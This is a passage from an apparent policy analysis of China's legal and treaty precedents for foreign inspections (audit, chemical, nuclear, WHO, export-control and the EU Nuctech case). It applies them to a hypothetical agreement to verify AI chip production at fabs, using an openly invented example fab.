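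In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its duties to the SEC, but the Senate's rules kept that provision out of the final law. Abolishing the PCAOB could have given China a chance to renegotiate, since China had signed its agreement with that body. An AI agreement would need to specify who takes over if an inspecting body ceases to exist.

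Logothetis, whom the SEC has since appointed, also wants to change how the board works. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports a plan to use audit firms' internal assessments to identify risky clients, which could allow the PCAOB to inspect more audits. In China, this might give the firms some indirect influence over which audits are inspected, a choice that the American account of the agreement leaves to the PCAOB alone.

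China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that scrutiny of the agreement is growing in Washington. Some politicians also want to restrict Chinese listings for reasons unrelated to auditing. In July 2026 Representative John Moolenaar and Senator Rick Scott asked the SEC to limit access to US capital markets for companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar* (2026). If Washington excluded those companies even when their auditors complied, China would have less reason to keep giving US inspectors access to audit papers.

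### From audit files to wafer logs

Article 177 should not itself block a chip declaration, because it covers securities regulators and documents about securities business. The way China worked around it is more useful as a model for chip inspections, because the secrecy and data laws also leave room for an inspection procedure without new legislation.

That procedure could adopt several terms of the 2022 agreement almost unchanged. For example, an inspectorate would itself choose which month of the hypothetical fab's records to see, such as March. An MIIT official would collect the wafer logs from the fab and pass them to the inspectors. The official would also attend the interviews, and the inspectors could read the 50% yield and the buyers' names in a closed room.

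Chip inspections would need different timing. PCAOB inspectors reportedly began work on 19 September 2022, about three weeks after the agreement. A few weeks' notice does limited harm in an audit inspection, because auditors must close their files soon after they finish a report and record any later additions. But a dishonest fab could use three weeks to rewrite its logs or move wafers out of the building. Fabs would have to seal their logs as they produced them, for example by depositing a digital fingerprint of each day's records with the inspectorate.

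Keeping secrets out of the records is much harder in a fab. An auditor can confirm a sale by matching an invoice to a payment, without knowing how the factory made the product. But a chip inspector needs the wafer count and the yield, so if officials classified those figures, removing them would make the declaration useless.

Even an ordinary audit of a chipmaker can cover yield, because yield affects the cost of each unsold chip. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, left the New York Stock Exchange in 2019, so China has not had to show its audit papers to foreign inspectors under the 2022 agreement.

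China could also keep its most sensitive companies out of the audit inspections by having them delist from American exchanges. When PetroChina left New York, American investors lost a stock, but the PCAOB could still inspect the auditors of Alibaba. An AI agreement would not work if fabs could leave in the same way. If the invented fab withdrew, the inspectors would lose track of 300,000 AI chips a month, and the declarations from other fabs would no longer add up to a reliable national total.

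The financial incentive may be the hardest part to reproduce. According to the PCAOB, Erica Williams, who chaired it in 2022, said that access was possible only because of the leverage Congress had created. The timing and Hong Kong's experience support her explanation, although an American agency has an interest in crediting its own legislature.

Hong Kong's audit regulator and the mainland finance ministry agreed in 2019 to cooperate. Yiu's *State secrets no more* reports that the ministry gave the regulator papers on seven companies after vetting them for national security. But Hogan Lovells' *Hong Kong audit regulator reaches landmark agreement over mainland audit papers* recounts that in October 2022 the regulator's chairman said it had waited more than a year for documents in five inquiries, because requests needed approval from different bureaus. That same autumn the PCAOB, an American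 regulator that could help to remove $1.3 trillion of Chinese shares from the market, was getting everything it asked for on time.

An AI agreement would have to offer China something of similar value, perhaps easier access to chipmaking equipment or equally intrusive inspections of American fabs. The benefit would also have to depend on China's cooperation. If Washington kept all its export controls no matter how openly Chinese fabs reported their production, Beijing would gain little from letting inspectors in.

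Finally, chip inspectors could not do all their work in Hong Kong. Even if officials cleared copies of a fab's wafer logs for transfer there, an inspector could not tell from them whether the fab had recorded every wafer. The PCAOB's work in Shanghai is therefore a better precedent than its first inspection in Hong Kong, because it shows that China will let a foreign government's inspectors examine records on the mainland. But the PCAOB reviews finished audits. To check current production, chip inspectors would need to compare the logs with the wafers and machines inside a working fab.

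## International inspectors in China under the chemical and nuclear treaties

Foreign inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, have been entering working factories in China since the late 1990s. They had completed 710 inspections there by March 2025, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). China provided for these visits with a State Council regulation and a set of ministry rules, without a special exception in the State Secrets Law.

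China's nuclear agreement gives inspectors much less access, because China decides which facilities they may choose from. The World Health Organization (WHO) team that went to Wuhan in 2021 to study the origins of COVID-19 had no treaty right to inspect anything, and it left without raw patient data it had requested.

### How a treaty takes effect

The State Council negotiates and concludes treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones. Under Article 81 of the Constitution, the president then ratifies those the committee approves (text in NUS Centre for International Law, *Compilation of provisions on treaty practice*, 2012).

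China's 1990 *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* lists the treaties that need ratification, including any that conflict with existing Chinese statutes. An AI agreement with inspections would therefore almost certainly have to go to the Standing Committee. The committee publishes the treaties it ratifies in its gazette, so a fab engineer could read the agreement, whereas the text of the 2022 audit agreement is still secret. China would also have to follow the same procedure to leave the agreement as to join it.

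Article 30 of the Foreign Relations Law, in force since July 2023, commits China to fulfil its treaties in good faith (Xinhua's English text, *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). Article 31 requires China to take measures to implement them, but implementation must not undermine sovereignty, national security or public interests.

*China's Foreign Relations Law* (Rudolf 2023) calls Article 31 the law's most concerning provision, because its terms are vague and Beijing's view of what violates them may change. If relations with Washington got worse, the Ministry of State Security could argue that showing inspectors a fab's yield had become a threat to security. Under international law, China could not cite its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty, but a fab manager would probably obey the ministry.

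There has been no sign of this so far in the chemical inspections. The OPCW carried out 89 inspections in China between April 2023 and March 2025, a period mostly after the law took effect. The 1998 American statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar escape clause, which lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

Chinese law has no general rule that a treaty prevails over a conflicting statute. Some statutes settle the question for their own field, such as the Civil Procedure Law, which requires courts to follow the treaty unless China has made a reservation. The State Secrets Law and the Counter-Espionage Law have no such clause. Some Chinese scholars argue that a ratified treaty ranks equally with statutes because the Standing Committee approves both, but an engineer on trial for leaking a yield figure could not count on the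 court to accept this argument.

Judges can also give a treaty some effect by interpreting ambiguous laws consistently with it. In 2002 the Supreme People's Court told them to do this in administrative cases about international trade. The instruction does not cover criminal cases, but a court that took the same approach to secrecy law could decide that information a treaty requires is not "illegally" provided.

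Even if a treaty outranked every Chinese statute, China would still need domestic rules to carry it out. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges China to declare its chemical plants, but it does not specify which form a Chinese company must use, where to send it or the penalty for refusing. Article VII therefore requires each member to adopt its own rules and name a national authority.

Beijing extended the Convention to Hong Kong, but the city needed separate legislation. A government briefing on the city's chemical weapons bill shows that officials were still preparing the law in September 2001, more than four years after the treaty took effect. An AI agreement that tracked chips through Hong Kong's traders could face a similar delay.

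### What chemical plants declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention divides chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemical weapons and a few of their closest ingredients, which have almost no commercial use. Schedules 2 and 3 cover industrial chemicals that could also help to make weapons. A fourth group covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals and could switch to making dangerous ones. The table summarises the Convention's rules for commercial plants.

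| Plant | Production figures it declares | Minimum notice of an inspection | Normal maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | Capacity and quantity for each chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Output in ranges, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Approximate total output, also in ranges | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Like the first two items of the sample declaration, the Schedule 2 declaration gives both what a plant could make and what it did make. It also includes a forecast for the coming year. But it has no equivalent of yield, and it describes where the chemicals went by type of destination and use, without naming each domestic buyer.

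The ranges for Schedule 3 chemicals would be too wide for chips. A plant can increase production from 200 to 1,000 tonnes without leaving its range. This matters little when inspectors mainly want to know whether a plant is making something banned, but with ranges that wide, the hypothetical fab could hide most of its 300,000 chips.

China had its domestic rules ready before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. The State Council issued a regulation on controlled chemicals in 1995, the Standing Committee approved ratification in 1996, and the chemical industry ministry published detailed rules in March 1997. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which now administers the controls, replaced those rules in 2018. In explaining the revision, it noted that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons was shifting its focus from weapons destruction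 to industry monitoring, and that China has more industrial sites subject to inspection than any other country.

MIIT's 2018 rules require companies that make, use, import or export controlled chemicals to file regular returns through an online system. For most commercial chemicals, the provincial industry department checks and combines the returns before sending them to MIIT for the national declaration. A company that expects to exceed its forecast for a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical must report the change at least 20 working days beforehand. Companies must keep production records for three years for Schedule 2 chemicals and one year for Schedule 3.

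The same rules forbid companies from refusing to make a declaration, falsifying it or leaving anything out. Officials who handle the data must protect the companies' commercial and technical secrets. In February 2025 MIIT added trial standards on deadlines, reviews and corrections, according to ChemRadar's *National Controlled Chemicals Data Reporting and Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration Work Standards* (2025).

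A company that obstructs an international inspection faces a warning and a fine of up to 30,000 yuan, a small sum for a chipmaker. Licensing probably matters more. Makers of the more sensitive chemicals need a special five-year permit, and to get one they must be able to meet their obligations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI agreement could similarly make a fab's operating licence depend on inspections.

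### Inspections on the factory floor

Under Article 42 of MIIT's rules, a plant above the inspection threshold must admit OPCW inspectors, supply the data the Convention requires and answer questions promptly. It must also let them see the areas their mandate covers and help them take samples. The fifth item of the sample declaration would require the same of a fab.

A national office within MIIT handles the day-to-day work, and officials accompany the inspectors. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023) describes a joint meeting of 17 government bodies that settles larger problems and coordinates the visits. Provinces and the main chemical-producing cities have their own offices. Under this system, a plant manager does not have to ask each agency separately whether the inspectors may come in.

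The Convention also gives inspectors much the same immunity as diplomats, and the host may not search their papers or seize their approved equipment. China may reject an inspector when the OPCW first proposes them for its list, but it may not remove anyone from a team after receiving notice of an inspection. Similar terms in an AI agreement would prevent the MSS from copying the files on an inspector's laptop or keeping out an expert at the last minute. Article 36 of the Foreign Relations Law already allows China to grant such immunities by treaty.

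Inspectors may interview plant staff only when representatives of the host country are present, and those representatives can object to questions they consider irrelevant. Inspectors may also read relevant records and ask the host to take photographs for them.

The OPCW's secretariat chooses which sites to inspect. In its declaration for 2022, China listed 1,450 plant sites, of which 1,390 were large enough to inspect. They made up about 28% of the world total. The Convention limits inspections of Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants to a combined 20 a year in any one country. China reached that limit in 2016, with 7 inspections of Schedule 3 plants and 13 of other organic chemical plants. It also received 8 inspections of Schedule 2 plants that year.

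The pace has slowed more recently. China had received 475 inspections under the Convention's industry article by April 2023. By the end of 2024 the number for civilian industry was 508, according to a November 2025 white paper from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. At that rate, roughly 20 a year, the OPCW would need about 70 years to visit every inspectable site once. Far fewer factories make advanced chips. If China had ten such fabs, 20 inspections a year would be enough to visit each one twice.

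Most of the remaining inspections concern chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War. Beijing is keen to have their destruction verified, so these inspections are little evidence of its willingness to expose its own secrets. Access to the small Schedule 1 facility at the Institute of Chemical Defence, which belongs to the Academy of Military Sciences, is better evidence. OPCW staff made a technical visit there in 2019, and China received a Schedule 1 inspection in 2022, so a military connection does not automatically keep international inspectors out.

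The pandemic kept many inspectors out of China. At a 2022 meeting of the OPCW's Executive Council, China (2022) noted the director-general's warning that Chinese travel restrictions would prevent the organisation from completing that year's industry inspections. China and the OPCW agreed on a temporary arrangement that allowed 14 Schedule 2 inspections and the one Schedule 1 inspection. China reports that inspections returned to their earlier level in 2023. A three-month gap in chip inspections would be more serious, because the hypothetical fab could finish 900,000 chips in that time.

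China also has some influence over the inspectorate. China (2025) told the Executive Council that it pays more than 20% of the OPCW's budget and has always filed its declarations on time. But it voted against that budget five years in a row from 2018 because it included funding to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Beijing seems much more comfortable with inspectors checking declarations than with investigations that assign blame.

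### Managed access and confidentiality

Managed access lets a host hide sensitive items while showing that it complies. The Convention sets out the method most fully for challenge inspections, in which one member accuses another of cheating and the OPCW sends a team at short notice. No country appears to have ever requested one. The host may remove papers from an office, cover equipment and displays, log off computers, and let only selected inspectors into certain rooms. It may also offer access to a random sample of rooms. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in another way.

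Routine inspections use some of the same ideas. When inspectors analyse a sample, they can set their instrument to identify only chemicals relevant to the Convention, so they learn whether a listed chemical is present without learning the rest of the company's recipe. In 2016 inspectors took and analysed samples on site during one of their visits to China.

The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016) and the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* are guides for plants that expect an inspection. In China, local officials check whether companies are ready. Chongqing's 2025 enforcement plan, for example, provides for random checks on two controlled-chemicals companies, and these checks include preparation for OPCW inspections.

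A fab could cover the screens that show its process settings but leave its wafer counters visible. Software approved by both sides could read the wafer logs and report only how many wafers had started, finished and failed. But managed access works better for finding a banned substance than for checking a total. Finding no trace of a nerve agent is useful to a chemical inspector even if half the control panels were covered. If a chip inspector cannot enter a room, however, the inspector cannot rule out another production line inside it, so the fab would have to show the wafer carriers going in and out.

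The OPCW protects what it learns by grading sensitive information as restricted, protected or highly protected. Staff sign secrecy agreements, and the director-general can waive the immunity of an employee who leaks. The grading starts with the declaration, and the OPCW's guide to industry declarations has a section on choosing the level. These protections would not declassify anything under Chinese law, but they would give a Chinese official reason to believe that a disclosed figure would stay within a known group of people.

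The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex lets members receive one another's annual declarations, so the United States can already obtain Chinese production data for sensitive chemicals. Reports on individual inspections circulate much less widely. The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues could do the same by giving member governments only the declared totals. The technical body would keep the wafer logs and interview notes and report whether they supported those totals.

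### The nuclear offer

China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1984. The following year it offered to open some of its civilian nuclear plants to inspection, according to Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. It was the last of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to make such an offer. The resulting agreement, IAEA's *Accord relatif à l'application de garanties en Chine* (1989), took effect in September 1989.

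China has a voluntary-offer safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It gives the agency a list of civilian facilities, and the agency chooses which to inspect. China can take a facility off the list. It had offered nine by 2004, and the IAEA has usually selected only a few, including a Russian-supplied uranium enrichment plant in Shaanxi.

The number is small because nuclear safeguards are meant to check that countries without nuclear weapons are not building any. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires those countries to accept inspections. China may lawfully have nuclear weapons, so the treaty does not require it to prove that its nuclear material stays in civilian use. The IAEA also has a limited budget, and it learns more by inspecting countries where diverting uranium to weapons would break the treaty.

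In December 1998, China signed an additional protocol, an agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more information. The protocol took effect in March 2002, according to an IAEA treaty list, and China was the first nuclear-weapon state to bring one into force. But it mainly concerns China's nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons, and it gives the IAEA much less access inside China than the standard version does in other countries.

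The voluntary offer would be a poor model for chips. If China could choose which fabs to list, it could open several that make chips for cars and leave out the 7-nanometre plant. The inspectors might confirm every figure on the list and still not know how many AI chips the country made.

Beijing's stated policy on a future nuclear treaty is more promising. In its November 2025 white paper, China supports a ban on producing uranium and plutonium for weapons, provided that the ban is multilateral, non-discriminatory and internationally verifiable. Such a treaty would control a dangerous technology by restricting production of a scarce ingredient, as a limit on AI chips would. But negotiations have been stuck for decades, so China has never had to decide which of its plants it would open to inspectors. In the same white paper, it insists that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and in accordance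 with each country's own conditions.

### The WHO mission to Wuhan

The WHO team arrived in Wuhan on 14 January 2021 and stayed for four weeks. Its 17 international experts worked with 17 Chinese experts on a joint study. The International Health Regulations oblige countries to share information about outbreaks, but they do not let the WHO enter a country or demand its hospital files. The team therefore depended on terms it had agreed with Beijing. Earlier that month, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, complained that China had not finished approving the team's entry.

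The main dispute was over data on 174 people who had caught COVID-19 in December 2019. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian infectious-disease specialist on the team, said the team had asked for anonymised data on each patient but received only a summary. Individual records would have shown what each patient was asked about possible exposure and how they answered. Dwyer said only about half had been to the Huanan market, where many people first suspected the outbreak had started.

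Other members of the team were more positive. Peter Daszak, who led the group studying animals, said his group had received important new data and found its Chinese colleagues open. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international side, acknowledged difficulties in getting raw data but thought some could have good reasons, including privacy law. When the WHO published the study on 30 March 2021, Tedros said the team had reported problems with access to raw data, and asked for fuller sharing in future.

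Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese side, rejected the criticism the next day. He said Chinese law barred people from taking away or photographing some of the data, but that the international experts had seen the database and analysed the material with their Chinese colleagues in Wuhan. He does not appear to have named the law. It cannot have been the Data Security Law or the Personal Information Protection Law, which both took effect later that year. In July, Chinese officials again cited patients' privacy when they rejected the WHO's plan for a second phase.

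The two accounts are partly compatible, because the experts could have seen parts of a database without receiving a usable record for each patient. Dwyer's account is more convincing on the main point, since Tedros and Ben Embarek also described problems with raw data. Privacy is also a weak reason to withhold records that no longer identify anyone, though removing names does not always make records anonymous.

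The dispute shows why a chip agreement would need to define "access to records" precisely. Liang was describing something very close to a reading room. The invented fab could show its inspectors a screen with "10,000 wafers, 50% yield" on it and claim to have opened its records. The treaty would have to entitle inspectors to see the entry for each wafer and give them enough time to check a sample they chose themselves.

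The lack of a treaty right only partly explains what happened in Wuhan. The WHO mission was also investigating a disaster for which foreign politicians were already blaming China, whereas a routine chemical inspection rarely embarrasses anyone. An inspection of a 7-nanometre fab would be politically closer to the WHO mission. But the OPCW can at least report that a member has refused something it promised, while the WHO could only ask again. In June 2025 Tedros said that China had still not supplied hundreds of virus sequences from early patients, despite repeated requests.

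### Legal steps for the sample declaration

The chemical treaty provides most of the pattern for admitting inspectors to a fab. China would need five main steps:

1. Negotiators would put the five items of the declaration into the treaty and specify which records inspectors may read for each. The text would cover notice, managed access, interviews and immunity. It would also settle which figures go to other governments, and whether the 50% yield leaves the fab at all.
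2. The State Council would conclude the treaty and the Standing Committee would ratify it. To reduce the risk from Article 31 of the Foreign Relations Law, the ratification decision could state that inspections within the treaty's limits are compatible with national security.
3. The State Council would issue an implementing regulation that obliges fabs to file the declaration, keep their wafer logs and admit inspectors. It would need much heavier penalties than 30,000 yuan. It would also set out how officials approve the disclosure of any secret figures and clear data for export.
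4. The regulation would name a national authority, most likely MIIT, to collect the declarations and escort the inspectors. A joint meeting modelled on the chemical one would include the secrecy administration, the MSS, the CAC and MOFCOM, so that a fab received one written clearance covering all of them.
5. The Standing Committee would pass a law stating that employees who answer inspectors' questions within the treaty's limits are not illegally providing secrets or intelligence. MIIT's chemical rules oblige plants to answer but give their staff no explicit immunity.

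The fifth step, putting the promise in a statute, goes beyond what China did for chemical inspections. Chemical workers appear to have managed without it, but their industry probably drew less attention from the MSS, which has never had a working group on the smuggling of industrial solvents. An engineer at a 7-nanometre fab would have more reason to want the statute.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect for China more than four years after China signed it in January 1993, partly because it needed 65 ratifications worldwide. An agreement between a few countries could take effect sooner. The Standing Committee normally meets every two months and could ratify the agreement and pass the law on employees at the same session, while the State Council prepared the regulation. The technical annex would probably take longer, since negotiators would have to agree on what counts as a fab, which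 rooms a fab may close to inspectors, and how an inspector can check a wafer count without seeing the process recipe.

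## Access demanded by foreign governments: US end-use checks and the Nuctech case

American officials have no treaty right to enter Chinese companies, but with MOFCOM's consent they have visited some for more than twenty years to see what became of goods exported from the United States. In October 2022 the US government began to penalise companies whose governments delayed a visit, and dozens of Chinese firms soon passed their checks.

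In 2024 the European Commission asked the European offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, for emails stored in China. Nuctech argued that Chinese law prevented it from providing them, and European judges wanted proof of this. In May 2026 the Chinese government forbade anyone to help with the request.

### How an end-use check works

The United States controls exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department can send an official to the foreign buyer before it licenses a sale or after the goods arrive. According to GAO (2004), the audit office of the US Congress, the later visit is meant to verify the item's use and location. In a fab, the official might find an imported machine, compare its serial number with the licence and ask what the company makes with it. The official would have no reason to count wafers, so the visit would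 reveal much less than the sample declaration.

If the department cannot carry out a check, it can put the company on its Unverified List. The Commerce Department (2002) published the first list in June 2002 with 11 names, nine of them in China. At first, a listing was only a warning to exporters. Since 2014, exporters have also been unable to use licence exceptions for a listed company, and they need a signed statement from it even for goods that require no licence.

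Beijing had long been wary of the visits because they touched on its sovereignty. In April 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, agreed on procedures for them with China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM). The text of the agreement does not appear to be public. MOFCOM arranges the visits and sends officials along. That same month BIS took a power-testing institute in Guangzhou off the list after completing a check there.

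Three years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) required exporters of most licensed goods worth over $50,000 to obtain a statement from MOFCOM on who would use the goods and for what. It also created a list of "validated end-users", Chinese companies that could receive certain goods without a licence for each shipment. In return, these companies had to agree to on-site reviews by American officials.

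SMIC was among the first five companies approved, in October 2007. It accepted the possibility of American visits in exchange for easier access to equipment. It is unclear whether officials ever reviewed one of its production lines under the scheme, and the United States has since blacklisted the company. But the exchange is a useful precedent for an AI agreement, because SMIC gained something directly by agreeing to allow visits.

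### The 60-day deadline

End-use checks in China largely stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic. American officials could not carry out a check unless MOFCOM scheduled it. BIS added 33 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List in February 2022 and another 31 that October.

On 7 October 2022, the day it announced broad new controls on advanced chips, BIS also set deadlines for end-use checks. As in the audit dispute, the company faces the consequences of its government's refusal. If a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts the procedure for adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days, it starts the procedure for the Entity List, the trade blacklist that SMIC is on.

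BIS removed 25 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List in December 2022 and 27 more in August 2023 after successful checks. In December 2022 it also moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List because the Russian government was still preventing visits.

The deadline probably helped, but it was not the only cause. Nine Chinese organisations came off the list on the day BIS announced the policy, so some visits had already taken place. China also dropped most of its pandemic restrictions that December, which made travel easier.

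Such a deadline would be generous for a fab. The invented fab could finish 600,000 AI chips before the first penalty procedure began and 1.2 million before the second, so an AI agreement would need deadlines measured in days.

### MOFCOM's guests

No Chinese statute appears to entitle foreign export-control officials to enter a company. The visits depend on MOFCOM's consent under the 2004 understanding. Article 32 of China's 2020 Export Control Law gives that consent some support by letting the Chinese export-control authorities cooperate with other countries under a treaty or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. The same article forbids people in China to give foreigners information related to export controls if this could endanger national security.

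A company that shows records to US inspectors also has to consider Article 36 of the Data Security Law, because the inspectors work for a foreign enforcement agency. MOFCOM's consent to the visit presumably covers what the company has to show, but no public source confirms that this consent also replaces MIIT's approval for industrial data. A cautious fab manager would therefore ask both ministries.

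MOFCOM already had the discretion to allow the visits, so they could resume without an amendment to any statute. The American policy meant that a refusal would do more harm to Chinese exporters. The same pressure would be less effective in obtaining a classified yield figure, because MOFCOM cannot declassify another body's secret. The secrecy administration, which is not responsible for protecting exporters, would have to be involved.

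It is hard to tell how often the checks take place in 2026. Neither government appears to have withdrawn from the 2004 understanding, but the only public sign of a successful visit is often a notice removing the company from the Unverified List. FreightWaves' *BIS pulls eight Chinese entities from Unverified List*, for example, names a Beijing supplier of liquid-crystal display materials among the companies that passed.

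No American check of a Chinese fab that makes 7-nanometre chips appears to be on record. Checks normally concern goods that the United States has allowed a company to buy, and Washington tries to keep advanced equipment away from such fabs, so there would be little occasion for one. The closest case is the memory-chip maker YMTC. BIS put it on the Unverified List in October 2022 and two months later, without having cleared it, moved it to the Entity List over the risk that it would supply Huawei and another blacklisted company.

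### Nuctech and the emails in China

The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation lets the European Commission investigate whether money from a foreign government gives a company an unfair advantage in Europe. Commission officials inspected Nuctech's offices in Poland and the Netherlands from 23 to 26 April 2024 and asked for the mailboxes of several employees who were Chinese citizens. Nuctech's European companies replied that the emails were on their parent company's servers in China. The Commission told them to preserve the mailboxes and continued to insist on access.

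According to Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for Foreign Subsidies*, the Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for obstructing an inspection, and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. It can also decide the case on the facts it has, which may be worse for the company than handing over the missing evidence.

In May 2024 Nuctech's Polish and Dutch companies asked the EU's General Court to annul the inspection decision and to suspend it in the meantime. They cited four articles of Chinese law.

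| Provision | What it restricts | What would make the transfer lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 31 | Exports of important data | Clearance through a security assessment |
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies | Official approval |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | Giving such bodies personal data stored in China | Official approval |
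| State Secrets Law, Article 28 | Sending state secrets abroad | Official approval |

The companies said they had to choose between EU penalties and punishment in China, including up to seven years in prison for the people responsible if the emails contained state secrets. They did not rely on Article 111 of the Criminal Law, which allows longer sentences.

### What the EU judges asked for

In *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), the president of the General Court of the European Union refused on 12 August 2024 to suspend the inspection. The president noted that a transfer would break the cited Chinese rules only if made without permission. Nuctech had not shown that the mailboxes contained state secrets, or that it had asked for permission and been refused. It had also not suggested another way to supply the information without breaking Chinese law.

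The court also did not accept the European companies' claim that they could not access the emails. The companies had not denied that staff could open the emails on laptops connected to the Chinese servers, and they had not explained why Chinese law should apply to companies established in Europe.

Nuctech's better argument was Article 36, which required no proof that anything was secret. But the penalties for companies that breach it are mainly fines. An EU court suspends a decision before the full hearing only if the applicant would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and judges normally consider financial loss reparable through compensation. Nuctech gave the court no figures showing that a fine would threaten its survival.

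The vice-president of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected Nuctech's appeal on 21 March 2025. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026), Nuctech had warned that it might have to suspend business or lose licences in China, but had not given enough concrete evidence. The ruling dealt only with urgency and did not decide whether the Commission's request was lawful.

The EU courts refused emergency protection to Nuctech, which cited Chinese secrecy law in general terms. They have not yet ruled that the law is irrelevant. If the hypothetical fab faced a similar demand for its yield, it would need to produce the classification decision or a written refusal from MIIT. It might be unable to produce either, since the document that classifies the yield could itself be secret.

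### A refusal on paper

An unnamed Chinese AI company lost its case even though it had the kind of proof that Nuctech lacked. Yicai reported the case on 30 November 2026, relying mainly on the company's lawyers. In July 2020, the company settled an American competitor's accusation of code theft. It agreed to submit its source code to an outside reviewer at most once a year for three years, and to settle disputes by arbitration in New York.

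About six weeks later China added some AI technologies to its list of restricted exports, and the new entries covered the company's software. The company applied for a licence, explaining that it needed to send the code abroad for review. The authorities refused the licence in January 2021. The company then invited the American side and the reviewer to examine the code in China.

The arbitrator rejected that offer, found the company in breach of contract and in May 2023 awarded the competitor $70 million. According to the company's lawyers, the arbitrator had also forbidden anyone to transfer the American company's own source code to China. On 15 October 2026 a Chinese court refused to enforce the award on grounds of public policy, because it conflicted with China's export controls.

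This was a private contract dispute, so it does not show how an EU judge would treat a government's refusal. But it exposes a weakness in the reading-room idea from the discussion of data exports, because inspection inside China works only if both sides have accepted it beforehand. A chip agreement would also have to provide for records that China restricts after signing, as it restricted the company's code. Otherwise, a single new catalogue entry could prevent inspectors from seeing the wafer logs.

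### From a trade complaint to a ban

Beijing first challenged the EU regulation as a trade matter. In January 2025, between the two court rulings, MOFCOM concluded after an investigation that the way the Commission applied the regulation created trade and investment barriers. The finding did not stop anyone in China from cooperating with the Commission, which did more inspection work on the case in Brussels that April.

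The European Commission opened an in-depth investigation into Nuctech on 11 December 2025. Its *Summary notice concerning the initiation of an in-depth investigation in case FS.100068* lists suspected grants, tax advantages and cheap loans, and traces control of Nuctech to the Chinese government through a state-owned nuclear company. Nuctech responded that it had "always operated independently", according to Xinhua's *Chinese firm Nuctech, China business chamber criticize "unfair" EU foreign subsidy probes* (2025). If the Commission is right about the ownership, Nuctech needed permission from its own ultimate owner, and the absence of any recorded request for it is harder to excuse.

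The General Court heard the main case on 14 April 2026, according to VBB's *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026), a note from Nuctech's lawyers. On 15 May, China's Ministry of Justice declared the Commission's cross-border investigation of Nuctech improper under Decree 835 and barred anyone from carrying it out or assisting it. The English text in Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026) contains no exception for harmless information.

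China's order gives Nuctech a clearer reason for not complying with the Commission, but it may have come too late for the pending case. The General Court's 2024 order states that judges assess an inspection decision on the facts known when the Commission adopted it, and the Commission adopted this one two years before the ban. A judge might also give less weight to a prohibition issued during the dispute. The ban proves that China forbids cooperation, but not that the emails contain anything sensitive.

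As of early December 2026, there appears to be no judgment in the main case, and the Commission does not appear to have closed its investigation. It is unclear whether the Commission ever obtained the disputed mailboxes. China has used the same power again. On 19 August, the Ministry of Justice barred people from helping with parts of an EU subsidy investigation into the online retailer JD.com, according to China Daily's *EU cross-border probe unfair* (2026).

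### The sovereignty objection

China disputes who may decide that information held in China must go to a foreign government, and its objection applies whether or not Nuctech's emails are secret. The Ministry of Justice accused the EU of violating international law by demanding broad and unnecessary information located in China. MOFCOM added that the Commission had compelled Chinese banks to cooperate and had sought large amounts of information unrelated to the investigation.

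China's objection has a serious legal argument behind it. International law gives states considerable room to regulate foreign conduct that affects them at home, but much less to exercise their powers on another state's territory, where they normally need consent. The General Court relied on earlier competition cases about regulating foreign conduct, then reasoned that the Commission must also be able to request information from companies outside the EU because it could not otherwise enforce its rules. China disputes that second step, and a right to judge Nuctech's conduct in Warsaw does not obviously include a right to use fines to obtain files held in Beijing.

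The EU's own laws strengthen the objection. Under its subsidies regulation, the Commission can inspect premises outside the EU only with the cooperation of the country concerned, so Beijing can fairly ask why a demand sent through a subsidiary should be exempt from that condition. The EU's data-protection law likewise does not recognise a foreign authority's order to transfer personal data unless an international agreement supports it. Brussels would probably object if MOFCOM threatened to fine Airbus's Chinese subsidiary until it produced emails from Toulouse.

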